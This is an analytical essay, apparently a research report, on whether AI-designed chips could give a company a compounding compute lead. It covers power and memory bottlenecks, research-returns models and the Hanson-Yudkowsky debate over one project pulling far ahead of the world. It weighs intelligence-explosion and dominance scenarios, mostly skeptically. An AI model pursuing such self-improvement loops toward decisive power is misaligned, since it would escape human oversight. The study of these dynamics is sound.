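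Alphabet, Google's parent company, evidently finds it expensive to wait for power. In December 2025 it agreed to buy the energy developer Intersect Power for $4.75 billion. PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* describes the deal as explicitly aimed at bringing energy and data-centre capacity online faster. Power probably limits where and how quickly companies can build new data centres more than it limits what their existing ones can do. A company that frees some power also still needs chips to use it, which means waiting for wafers and memory.

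Where power is the limit, an efficient operator has a considerable lead. With a PUE of 1.09, Google gets 25% more computing power from a given grid connection than an operator at the size-weighted average of 1.36. That is a bigger advantage than anyone has demonstrated for an AI layout tool. But PUE cannot fall below 1, so Google can gain at most another 9%, while the other operator can gain up to 36%. Further progress therefore tends to close the gap. Suppliers of cooling equipment are also building machine learning into their products, which should help the less efficient operators catch up.

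The extra computing power also does little to improve the next round of cooling control, because this kind of learning depends on how long the system has run and how varied its data is. Luo and colleagues' system took readings every five minutes, so it collected only about 300 examples a day, and more processors would not have sped that up. Its savings grew during the trial, perhaps because it had more data, though the researchers also mention software fixes and cooler weather. DeepMind also says that its systems improve as they collect data.

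The saved power could still help to train a better general model, which might find savings elsewhere, but an extra 1% or 2% of power would help very little. Spending the profit from the extra computing on power stations would at least avoid the PUE ceiling.

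## From a better chip to general AI capability

Compute fungibility is the degree to which a company can use processing power gained by one route for any other AI workload. Electricity saved on cooling can power any chip in a data centre, but not every chip can do every AI job. Fungibility depends on whether the chips can switch workloads, for example from answering users' questions to training a new model, and whether their owner can use them for general AI without acquiring new skills or getting anyone's permission.

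Graphics processors (GPUs), which do much of the world's AI work, can easily switch between training models and running them for users. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* (2026), an analysis of the chip market, gives the example of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. Elon Musk's company xAI first used the GPUs there for training, and Anthropic now rents them to run its Claude models for users.

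xAI had the chips, but according to Stratechery its models weren't getting much use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site. An owner who can't make good use of its chips can therefore rent them to a company that can. But then the owner gets money and the tenant gets the capability, whereas the sixth premise of the compounding argument says that the holder of the compute can convert it.

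Meta had more of the necessary skills. In mid-2025 it used roughly half of its AI compute for the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and it has probably shifted a good deal of that to general AI since then. It also offered leading researchers very large pay packages, which suggests that it didn't think chips alone would be enough. Epoch AI estimates that the five developers of general AI with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a lot of compute could still move to new owners or new uses.

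### Following one gain down the chain

The second premise is that a gain in design carries through manufacturing and yields more usable compute. OpenAI claims that AI helped make the matrix units of its Jalapeño chip 10% smaller. It hasn't said how much of the chip these units fill, but if they fill 30%, the reduction frees 3% of the chip's area.

The simplest use of that area is to make the chip smaller, so that about 3% more chips fit on each wafer. If every extra chip works, gets its memory and reaches a data centre, the owner has 3% more compute. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, training compute grows by 3% in about a week.

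The fivefold rise is a demanding standard of comparison because much of it comes from higher spending and longer training. The table also compares gains of 3% and 10% with two slower trends.

| Yardstick | Yearly growth | Time to grow 3% | Time to grow 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for leading training runs | 5 times | 7 days | 22 days |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5 times | 12 days | 38 days |
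| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | 27 days | 87 days |

Designers could instead keep the chip the same size and fill the freed area with more matrix units. The same 30% of the chip would then hold 11% more of them, which is about how much training compute grows in 24 days. The extra units help only if memory can supply them with data.

A small percentage gain can still add a lot of computing power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2025. Three percent of that is about 52,000 H100s, probably enough to keep at least one GPT-4-scale training run going continuously. But that gain would be small compared with OpenAI's recent growth, which had quadrupled its compute in a year.

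The gain looks much larger when measured in dollars. McKinsey's *Frontiers of compute* puts the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2026 at over $700 billion, most of it on AI infrastructure. If everything they bought delivered 10% more performance per dollar, the improvement would be worth some $70 billion, enough to justify almost any spending on design tools. Yet a company that had the 10% gain to itself would reach a given scale of training only about three weeks sooner, because its compute is growing so fast.

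No layout tool has come close to a gain of that size. Making an AI chip's logic die, the part that does the calculating, 3% smaller would cut the cost of the chip's components by only about 0.4%, because the die made up about 13% of that cost in late 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. The components for Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon's chips cost $52 billion that year, so the saving would be roughly $200 million. That would easily pay for the software, but it would hardly change how much AI anyone could train.

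Dean (2025) expected little from chip design in the first years of his forecast, even though it was a forecast of extremely fast AI progress. *Compute Forecast*, his supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, assumed that leading AI companies would automate the design of specialized chips in 2027. He expected this to raise the efficiency of the average new chip from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of an H100, a gain of 9%. He thought most automated research effort would go elsewhere.

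### How more compute makes AI more capable

Compute can raise capability during training, when the finished model runs, and in the research that comes before either.

The argument that better chips make AI more capable through training began with scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's performance to the resources used to train it. The best-known early papers, from 2020 and 2022, found that language models improved predictably as developers used more compute. Models and training methods have changed a great deal since then, so newer evidence is more useful.

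*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and separated the effect of training compute from the effects of release date and developer. For the best models, compute explained 80% to 90% of the differences in performance. Ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to about 69%.

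By the same formula, 3% more compute would take a model from 50% to about 50.25%, and 10% more would take it to 50.8%, but few users would notice either improvement.

The study covers only models from October 2022 to March 2025, so it misses the newest ones, and it counts only training compute. Its result for the best models also partly reflects the companies that could afford the most compute, although the method accounts for lasting differences between developers.

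Mertens and colleagues also found large differences in how efficiently developers use compute. Among smaller models, the most efficient developer got about 60 times as much out of each unit of compute as a typical small developer. Even within one company, some models were more than 40 times as efficient as others. A chip company building its first general model could lose far more through inexperience than it gained from a better chip. This is the main difficulty with the sixth premise for anyone who isn't already a leading AI developer.

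Compute can also improve a finished model's answers. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on rules for the use of AI, lists several ways to do this, including sampling many answers and letting a model reason for longer. Some of these use as much compute as a small training run. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) had already noted that many attempts by a small model, with a way to choose among them, could match fewer attempts by a larger one.

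Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. This suggests that reasoning at length is important, but it doesn't explain the whole difference, because developers also trained the reasoning models differently.

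AI companies use more compute for research than for training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs for released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. The share was 12.3% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 22.6% at its competitor MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data, unreleased models and other research.

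A company with 3% more compute would therefore probably use much of it for extra experiments. Their value is hard to predict, since one experiment may lead to a method that makes every later model cheaper to train, while the next fifty may produce nothing useful. Competitors can also learn from published results and released models. In a separate essay, Epoch AI argues that this probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. It could much more easily make up for a difference of a few percent.

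*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, argues that doubling the world's compute doubles what is available for both training and inference, so companies can run twice as many copies of a better model and buy more chips with the revenue. This reasoning applies well to GPUs, but less well to new chips that can do only some of the work.

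### Chips that do only some jobs

The HC1, a demonstration chip from the Canadian start-up Taalas, can run only Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, because Taalas built the model into the circuits instead of loading it as software. Taalas says the chip produces over 17,000 tokens a second for each user, almost ten times as many as earlier systems according to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*. But Willison (2026) points out in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* that the model dates from July 2024. It was therefore already 19 months old when Taalas announced the chip. A company couldn't use HC1s to train a successor or even to run a newer model, however many it owned.

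Cerebras, an American chip company, makes a more flexible product. Its WSE-3 chip takes up a whole wafer and has 44 gigabytes of memory on the silicon itself. It can read this memory about 6,000 times as fast as an H100 can read its own, so it produces text very quickly. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results after each step before any of them can start the next. Stratechery considers the connections between Cerebras chips too weak for the chips to be attractive for training.

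Jalapeño does only inference, but Shan and colleagues saw it run several models OpenAI hadn't made, as well as the video game *Doom*. Nvidia's Rubin handles both training and inference, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Broadcom debut custom Jalapeño chip for AI inference* (2026) notes.

These chips gain speed or efficiency partly by giving up other uses. Taalas's chip has the largest gains in this group and the fewest uses. A better layout doesn't limit what a chip can do, because a GPU with shorter wires can still run every program it ran before, but the gains from layout are small.

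Software can also tie compute to one manufacturer. Many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and engineers have to adapt them before they run well on other chips. Language models are making this work easier. Shan and colleagues report that OpenAI had no code of its own for the attention method in DeepSeek's models until the Jalapeño tests, when Codex wrote some without help from the company's specialists. They think Nvidia's advantage in software may be disappearing. If so, general AI is making compute more interchangeable, and companies with the best coding models will benefit first.

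### Memory, packaging and factory capacity

A better layout of the logic die doesn't give a company more of the memory and packaging that an AI chip also needs. Memory accounted for 63% of component costs in late 2025 and packaging for another 15%, according to Epoch AI.

The main bottleneck has moved several times. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a packaging shortage in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by a memory shortage that Epoch expects to last through 2027. All three memory makers have sold nearly everything they can produce. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines, including the lithography machines.

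Wafers for logic dies were easier to get at first. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025 but only about 12% of its most advanced logic production, so they could outbid phone makers for more. Wafers have become scarcer as AI chips have moved to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, and SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, now calls the shortage one of the biggest constraints on new AI data centres. Dean had correctly expected memory and packaging to limit production but thought a wafer shortage before 2028 was very unlikely.

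Smaller dies help when wafers are scarce. If memory is scarce too, the extra dies have to wait for it, so a 3% saving in area produces no additional chips until the memory makers catch up. During that time, the second premise would be false for that gain. Where electricity is the limit, the area saving doesn't help either unless the new circuits also use less power.

Memory also limits what a finished chip can do. A GPU running a language model has to read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory to produce each new token. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so a model with 67 gigabytes of weights takes at least 20 milliseconds per token, however fast the matrix units are. That limits a single user to 50 tokens a second, though the chip can serve other users with the same read of the weights. Adding matrix units helps much more with training and with processing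 prompts, where the chip can do many calculations on each piece of data it reads.

### Can inference chips free others for training?

A chip that can't train models may still help its owner train them by freeing up GPUs. If OpenAI moves ChatGPT to Jalapeño, it can reassign the GPUs that ran ChatGPT to research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so moving all inference to new chips would roughly double the compute available for research.

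This is a strong reply to the objection that inference-only chips aren't fungible. Although an inference-only chip can't switch to other work, its owner can move other chips to that work if some of them are general enough to do it. The owner also has to be able to keep the GPUs. A company that rents them could save money by ending the contract, and another developer might then get them.

Some AI research can run on inference chips. Developers use finished models to write artificial training data, and reinforcement learning requires a model to produce many attempts at each problem. Dean imagined a company running about a million copies of an AI researcher by the end of 2027, mostly on specialized inference chips. A limit on training compute alone would leave out much of this work.

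However, a better inference chip can free only the GPUs that OpenAI uses for inference. Once OpenAI has moved all its inference off GPUs, a better chip can't free any more, but it can still handle growing demand that would otherwise need GPUs again. OpenAI won't reach that point soon, because it expects only a limited number of Jalapeño systems in 2026, according to Axios.

The shortages also limit production of a new inference chip. Jalapeño needs the same kind of memory as Rubin, and Shan and colleagues say that its main die is made with TSMC's 3-nanometre process, as Rubin's is. While memory and wafers are scarce, some of the chips that OpenAI gains may use supplies that Nvidia would otherwise have used to make chips for other customers. OpenAI would still gain an advantage if it secured more of the supply, but that part of its lead would come from its purchasing contracts, not from its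 design tools.

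## When a feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

A company that gets more compute from better chips can use some of it to design the next chips. The third premise of the compounding argument is that the extra compute improves this design work, and the fourth is that the improvement is large enough to keep the loop going. Economists' standard model for the fourth premise compares how much additional research helps with how quickly further progress gets harder.

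### The standard model

The economist Charles Jones published the model in 1995 to explain economic growth, and both *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and Cunningham and colleagues start from it. For chips, let S be performance per dollar, and let R be research input, the amount of work that goes into improving chips each year. Then:

Growth rate of S = k × R^λ × S^(−β)

The constant k only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only 41%. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder progress gets as chips improve. If β is 0.2, each doubling of performance lowers the growth rate by 13% unless research input rises.

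Suppose research input grows by the same percentage every year. The extra research speeds up progress, the growing difficulty slows it down, and the growth rate of S settles where the two effects cancel. S then grows λ/β times as fast as R. This ratio is r, the returns to research. If r is 5, performance doubles five times for each doubling of cumulative research input.

There is no loop yet, because people do all the research and better chips don't produce more people. Now suppose AI does all of it, and the amount of research, R, is proportional to chip performance, S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, so that r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, for example, doubling performance raises the growth rate by 74%. If r is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, it falls.

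### What the history of chips says about r

The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The data imply a high value of r, although people often cite this result as evidence against runaway progress.

The American Economic Association's *A dearth of ideas* (2020), a summary of the study, gives the growth rate of density as a constant 35% a year, compounded continuously, which is equivalent to doubling every two years. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports from an earlier version of the study that research productivity in semiconductors fell by about 6.8% a year. Since density kept growing at the same rate, research input must have risen by about 6.8% a year.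 Dividing 35 by 6.8 gives an r of about 5.

At 6.8% a year, an eighteenfold increase takes about 43 years. Over that time the number of researchers doubled about four times and density doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of density raised the number of researchers needed to keep up the pace by about 15%, so progress did get harder, but much more slowly than chips improved.

Forethought reaches a similar figure for computing power per dollar. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, start with an r of about 5 for all inputs to hardware research. They then make several adjustments:

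1. AI could replace thinking but not laboratory equipment. If thinking makes up 60% of the inputs, r falls to about 3.
2. Better chips let a company run more AI researchers and also train more capable ones, which roughly doubles r to 6.
3. The easiest discoveries go first, so r has probably fallen since, perhaps to 4.
4. Some experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, which lowers r by some further amount.

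Davidson and colleagues conclude that r is still "comfortably above 1", though they call their work a rough research note. The 60% in the first step is an assumption, and the second step applies to general AI systems much more than to a layout tool.

There are other reasons to doubt that r is still 5. Epoch AI explains that the conventional model infers the returns to research from past growth rates, and objects that researchers can't do all their work in parallel. Chip companies added researchers gradually over four decades. If AI suddenly supplied ten times as much research, much of it might have to wait for the results of earlier experiments.

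Recent figures also suggest a lower value of r. Estimates by Wong and colleagues imply that the effort needed to design a new chip rises by about a quarter every year, while AI chips' performance per dollar grows by 49%. If total research input were growing as fast as design effort, r would be about 1.8. This is crude, because design is only part of chip research and the number of new designs also changes, but it shows how much the estimate of r depends on which years and inputs are counted.

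For comparison, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. Returns to research may therefore be higher in chips than in AI software. This makes the chip loop look promising, but less so after accounting for how much of the research a narrow tool can do.

### A tool that does part of the research

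The estimates above assume that AI does all the research, or at least all the thinking. The following version for a narrow tool is an illustration rather than a published result.

Suppose the tool does a share α (alpha) of the research and engineers do the rest. The tool's output rises with its compute to the power ε (epsilon). If ε is 1, twice the compute gives twice the output, and if ε is 0.2, it gives only 15% more. The tool always runs on the latest chips, so its compute rises in step with their performance. Research input is then:

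R = (engineers' work)^(1−α) × (tool's output)^α

A 1% better chip raises the tool's output by ε percent, which raises total research by α × ε percent. In the long run, that improves chips by α × ε × r percent. This product is therefore the loop gain, and growth accelerates only if it is above 1. If it is below 1, the tool multiplies the steady growth rate by:

(1 − α) / (1 − αεr)

The top of the fraction is below 1 because a growing workforce now adds to only part of the research. The bottom reflects the feedback from better chips. If r is 5 and a tool does a tenth of the research, the multiplier is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, when ε is 1. When ε is 0.2, it is 0.9/0.9, or 1.0, so the loop adds nothing to the long-run growth rate. The table gives more cases with r at 5.

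| Tool's share of research (α) | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 1.0 | 1.03 | 1.09 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 0.82 | 1.0 | 2.8 | accelerates |
| 60% | 0.57 | 1.0 | accelerates | accelerates |

When ε is 0.2, the multiplier is 1.0 whatever the tool's share. Without the tool, chips improve five times as fast as research input grows. The output of a tool with an ε of 0.2 grows one fifth as fast as chips improve, the same rate at which the workforce would have grown. With a lower ε, the tool's output grows more slowly than the workforce it replaced would have, and long-run growth slows.

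In practice, a company would avoid the slowdown by buying more computers for the tool or moving engineers back to the tool's tasks, but the formula includes neither option. It also leaves out the initial gain from adopting the tool. A tool that does its share of the work better or more cheaply than people would still be worth having, but that gain would come only once.

Even a strong loop takes a long time to have its full effect. Suppose that λ is 1, engineers' work grows by 6.8% a year, and a tool with an ε of 1 automates a tenth of the research. Growth eventually reaches 1.8 times its old rate, but it is only 1.13 times that rate after five years, 1.26 times after ten and 1.46 times after twenty. If λ is lower, the change is slower. A company waiting for this loop to give it a decisive lead would have to keep the tool from its rivals for decades, and the record of EDA tools suggests it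 would struggle to do so for even two years.

By contrast, if AI took over all the thinking, which is 60% of the research, an ε of 1 would give a loop gain of 3. With the same growth figures, and ignoring manufacturing delays and physical limits, the model's growth rate would become infinite in under seven years. This isn't a forecast, but it shows that α matters enormously. With the same r, the loop fades for a narrow tool but accelerates for a fully automated research department.

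### Bottlenecks

The formula for R allows human and AI work to substitute for each other, so with enough output from the tool, a company could reach any level of research without hiring another engineer. Economic predictions of runaway growth usually need a similar assumption. The arguments for explosive growth reviewed in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) depend on AI that can flexibly substitute for human labour.

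A layout tool can't find a bug in the RTL, no matter how many excellent layouts it produces, so a more realistic model would treat layout and verification as separate jobs that both have to be finished. Suppose a project takes 100 days and the tool's part takes 10. Making the tool ten times as fast would cut the project to 91 days, and even an infinitely fast tool would cut it only to 90.

The loop weakens as the tool improves. Once the tool is ten times as fast, its part takes one of the 91 days, so α has in effect fallen from 10% to 1.1%. Even with an ε of 1, the growth multiplier drops from 1.8 to about 1.05, and it keeps falling towards 1.0 as the tool gets faster.

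A limited, one-time gain could still be valuable. Finishing the work in 90 days instead of 100 is like having 11% more research input. If r is 5, chips would eventually be about 69% better than they would otherwise have been, or about a year and a half ahead under Moore's law. The full gain would take decades to arrive, and it would be much smaller if r has fallen.

General systems may get past bottlenecks by learning to do the remaining tasks. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model several fields of research that help one another. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the research in other fields leads to infinite growth within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't change this result if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

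The simulation combines the 5% figure with full automation of software research, which requires something close to a general AI researcher. The figure therefore doesn't help the case for narrow tools, even though a layout tool could perhaps do 5% of chip research.

A company could also combine several narrow tools. If the tools' work can substitute for other research, as in the original formula, their loop gains add. Three tools that each did a tenth of the research, with an ε of 0.5, would have a combined loop gain of 0.75 and would nearly triple the steady growth rate. Combining tools is the most plausible way for narrow AI to produce a strong loop. The company would need tools for verification, architecture and manufacturing research as well as layout, and for some of these jobs the best tool is already a general language model.

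### Forethought's three loops

Forethought estimates what would happen in three feedback loops if AI automated whole fields instead of single tasks. In the last column, an order of magnitude means a factor of ten in effective compute.

| Loop | What AI would do | Main delay | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve algorithms, training data and other AI software | About 3 months to train a new model | About 50% | 12 to 13 orders of magnitude |
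| Chip technology | All the thinking in chip research at firms such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML | Many months to bring new technology into factories and make enough chips | About 65% | About 6 |
| Chip production | Build and run chip factories with robots, including mining and transport | Years to build a factory | About 80% | About 5 |

The slowest loop, in which robots build factories and more robots, has the best chance of accelerating. Twice as many robots could build twice as many factories and robots, so r is about 1 even before the robots improve their own design, and any improvement raises it. Scarce raw materials could lower r. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economics of full automation, similarly find that automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, whereas automating research might not.

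Software has the lowest odds because its r seems to be close to 1. Forethought puts the chance of acceleration at about 75% for the software and chip-technology loops together, and about 90% for all three loops together. These odds leave out regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, so Forethought's overall estimates would be lower.

Forethought's figure of six orders of magnitude for possible improvement in chip technology covers new kinds of transistor, new lithography machines and everything else that chip researchers might invent. At the current growth of 49% a year in performance per dollar, a millionfold improvement would take about 35 years. A layout tool has much less room to improve chips, because shorter wires can't make a chip a million times better.

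Its probabilities also apply only after AI has taken over all the thinking in a field. Forethought expects this to happen later in chips than in software. Much of the knowledge passes directly from experienced researchers to new ones, so developers have little data to train AI on. The tasks also vary more than in software, and testing an idea often requires a physical experiment.

### Experiments and factories

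Physical experiments limit the loop in two ways. They lower α, because part of chip research is building and measuring test structures, which layout software can't do. They also take time that faster processors don't shorten. A foundry has to heat and stress real samples to learn whether a transistor will survive ten years of use, however quickly it can generate new designs with its computers.

Factories add a delay to every round. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* discusses a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, in which AI does the research that keeps Moore's law going. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years.

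The model requires each round to take half as long as the last, indefinitely. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, performance can't become infinite in a finite time, even if each round brings a bigger improvement than the last. Fabricating and packaging a 5-nanometre chip takes about 26 weeks. If that were the minimum, Solomonoff's first doubling would take two years, the second one year, and every later one six months.

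Doubling every six months would still be about four times as fast as Moore's law, so manufacturing delays alone wouldn't make the loop harmless. But they would stop the loop from getting any faster. The six months also don't include time to design the chip, and Solomonoff's model leaves out the rising difficulty of research, its growing cost and the physical limits on chips.

Even after a new chip leaves the factory, it takes time to speed up the design of later chips. Forethought estimates from the growth in Nvidia's AI chip revenue that making as many new AI chips as already exist would take about 12 months. A company that replaced its chips at that pace would still run most of its design tools on older chips for most of a year. It could shorten this delay by reserving the first new chips for design work, which needs only a small part of its total compute.

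Chan and colleagues concentrate on software partly because hardware improvements usually require years of manufacturing and construction. The 22 researchers, including people at OpenAI and Anthropic, argue that governments should prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion. Yet they mention better chips powering better design tools only as an example of the feedback loops in past technologies. They think AI might be different because of how much work it would contribute to its own successor. That is, they expect α, as defined above, to become very large.

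### Are current loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the feedback loop in which AI systems help improve AI software. The estimate doesn't cover chips, and they leave modeling software and hardware research separately to future work. It is still a useful comparison because AI companies have automated far more of their software research than anyone has automated of chip layout research.

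Research input and the efficiency of AI algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so the returns to research are about 1, meaning that 1% more research input makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. For that gain to lead to another 1% gain, each full point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

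The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's staff reported that a later Claude model made them about four times as productive. If the 16 points accounted for all of that increase, each point would have raised productivity by 9%. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop gain of about 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the loop even weaker. But the estimate is an average over the period, and they expect the effect of each new point to be growing. Their calculation also holds compute fixed and leaves out what AI companies can buy with their revenue. Chan and colleagues agree that the loop has not reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably getting close.

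General systems can help with most parts of AI research, yet their loop gain is 0.6, so a value near 1 for a layout tool is very hard to believe. Chips may have a higher r than software, but a tool that does 2% of the research would have a loop gain of only 0.1 even with an r of 5 and an ε of 1.

### What has been measured for chip tools

Only r has a value based on decades of data, and that value is for chip technology as a whole. Nobody has published an r for layout alone. The r for layout is probably much lower, since layout has less room for improvement.

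No one has measured α directly either. Verification takes about half the time of a chip project, which suggests that a tool covering all of it could do a large share of the design work. Macro placement is only one step in physical design, so its share must be far smaller. Both shares would be smaller if the total also included research on transistors, memory and manufacturing equipment.

The available evidence only hints at the value of ε. The earlier example of a tool that picks the best of many runs gives a rough estimate. If luck alone makes the layouts differ, going from 15 runs to 100 raises the expected gain by about 44%, which corresponds to an ε of 0.19. Between 100 runs and 1,000, ε falls to 0.11. A tool that learned from its runs might do better, but ArchAgent searched more than 12,000 prefetcher designs for a 0.3% gain, which suggests that returns can fall very low.

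*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent that optimizes an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Such agents may quickly take the low-hanging fruit and then achieve little more. If chip tools work the same way, an ε measured during a tool's first successes would be too high for later rounds.

Spending offers another way to estimate the loop's strength. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company spends its research budget efficiently, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage by which research rises when that input rises by 1%. For a design tool's compute, that percentage is α × ε. With r at 5, the loop would accelerate only if chip companies spent more than a fifth of their research budgets on running these tools.

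AlphaChip's loop gain is far below 1. At the San Diego group's cloud prices, one run of the pre-trained version on BlackParrot cost about $2,100. Laying out 25 blocks, the number AlphaChip placed for Trillium, would cost around $50,000. That is 0.05% of a $100 million design budget, which gives a loop gain of about 0.003. Spending ten times as much on pre-training and repeated runs would raise it to only 0.03. The method could underestimate the gain if companies haven't yet realized how useful extra compute would be, but even the 0.03 figure would have to be too low by a factor of more than 30 for the gain to reach 1.

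Spending on agents could change much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If chip companies began to spend heavily on agents, the loop would strengthen, though general language models would be responsible for most of it.

Chip companies and EDA vendors could measure ε fairly easily by running the same tool on the same designs with 1, 10 and 100 times the usual compute, repeating each run to average out luck, and comparing the power and timing of the finished layouts. They could also publish how much of their research budgets goes to running design tools. These two figures would be much better evidence for the third and fourth premises than claims that a tool is "up to" 50 times as fast.

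## Whether a compounding lead in one field becomes a general lead

If a chip company did build an accelerating loop, it would have excellent chips, but it would still need to turn them into power over other industries before its rivals caught up. Robin Hanson stated this problem precisely in November 2008, during an argument about AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. "Foom" is their word for a very sudden rise in an AI's abilities.

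### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson asked his readers to imagine a venture capitalist reading a business plan from a company called UberTool. In his terms, one type of tool "aids" another if people use the first to improve the second. Tools can also aid each other in a circle, as when design software aids chips and chips aid design software. If the circle is short and the aid is strong, the tools can improve one another quickly for a while.

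UberTool thinks it has found an exceptionally good set of such tools. It might sell a few minor patents, but it keeps its main improvements secret and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of succeeding. He thought bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

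His test case was Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan to use computers to make people better at intellectual work, including building better computer tools. He led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed about a thousand computer professionals a mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Few groups have had such a head start in such an important technology, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team broke up.

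In *Friendly Teams*, one of the 2008 posts, Hanson points out that the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive even at improving the tools themselves. He doubts that a glimpse of modern software would have helped much. Good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of people who build and use such tools.

Engelbart's failure is weak evidence because it is a single case, he never tried to take over the world, and he demonstrated his best work in public. A rich company that kept its tools secret might do better, although secrecy would cut it off from most of the people who could find small improvements.

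### What Engelbart's loop left out

Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart would have failed even if he had followed UberTool's plan. He thought the tools helped with too little of the work. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would be 2%, because most of the effort goes into thinking of something to write, which a mouse doesn't help with. The cycle of improvement also left out the researchers' brains, so the tools got better but the researchers did not.

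He also considered how much of its own progress a company creates. If UberTool creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% rise in its productivity speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%, because the rest still arrives at the pace of the outside world. A chip designer's share is surely larger than 1%, but foundries, memory makers and equipment makers also contribute a great deal. If the designer created a quarter of the improvement in its chips, the same 50% rise would speed up progress by 12.5%.

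Yudkowsky therefore expects a company to advance faster than the rest of the world only if it brings most of the sources of its progress into its own feedback loop. He thinks an AI that improved its own thinking could do this. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, he observes that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could use its gains to improve its own hardware and algorithms. He considers such an AI different in kind from Engelbart's tools because the part that has the ideas would improve too.

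Hanson replied that a model with only two factors that speed each other up can easily predict an explosion if it leaves out everything that slows them down. He thought the real disagreement was about whether one project could get far ahead of all the others.

Hanson thinks that whether a lead in one field becomes a general lead depends on how AI improves. He distinguishes a system's architecture, its few most important design choices, from its content, its many small and separable parts. If AI improves mainly by gaining content, developers can trade content and the whole industry speeds up together. To pull far ahead, one project would need a series of powerful architectural insights that its rivals lacked. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it by about a million, and Hanson thinks even that would be nowhere near enough.

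In his later book *The Age of Em*, Hanson restates the scenario he doubts, in which a small team starts with resources that are tiny on a global scale and finds one big innovation in AI architecture (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2016, *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*). A leading chip company would start with far more money and compute, so its plan is less far-fetched in this respect.

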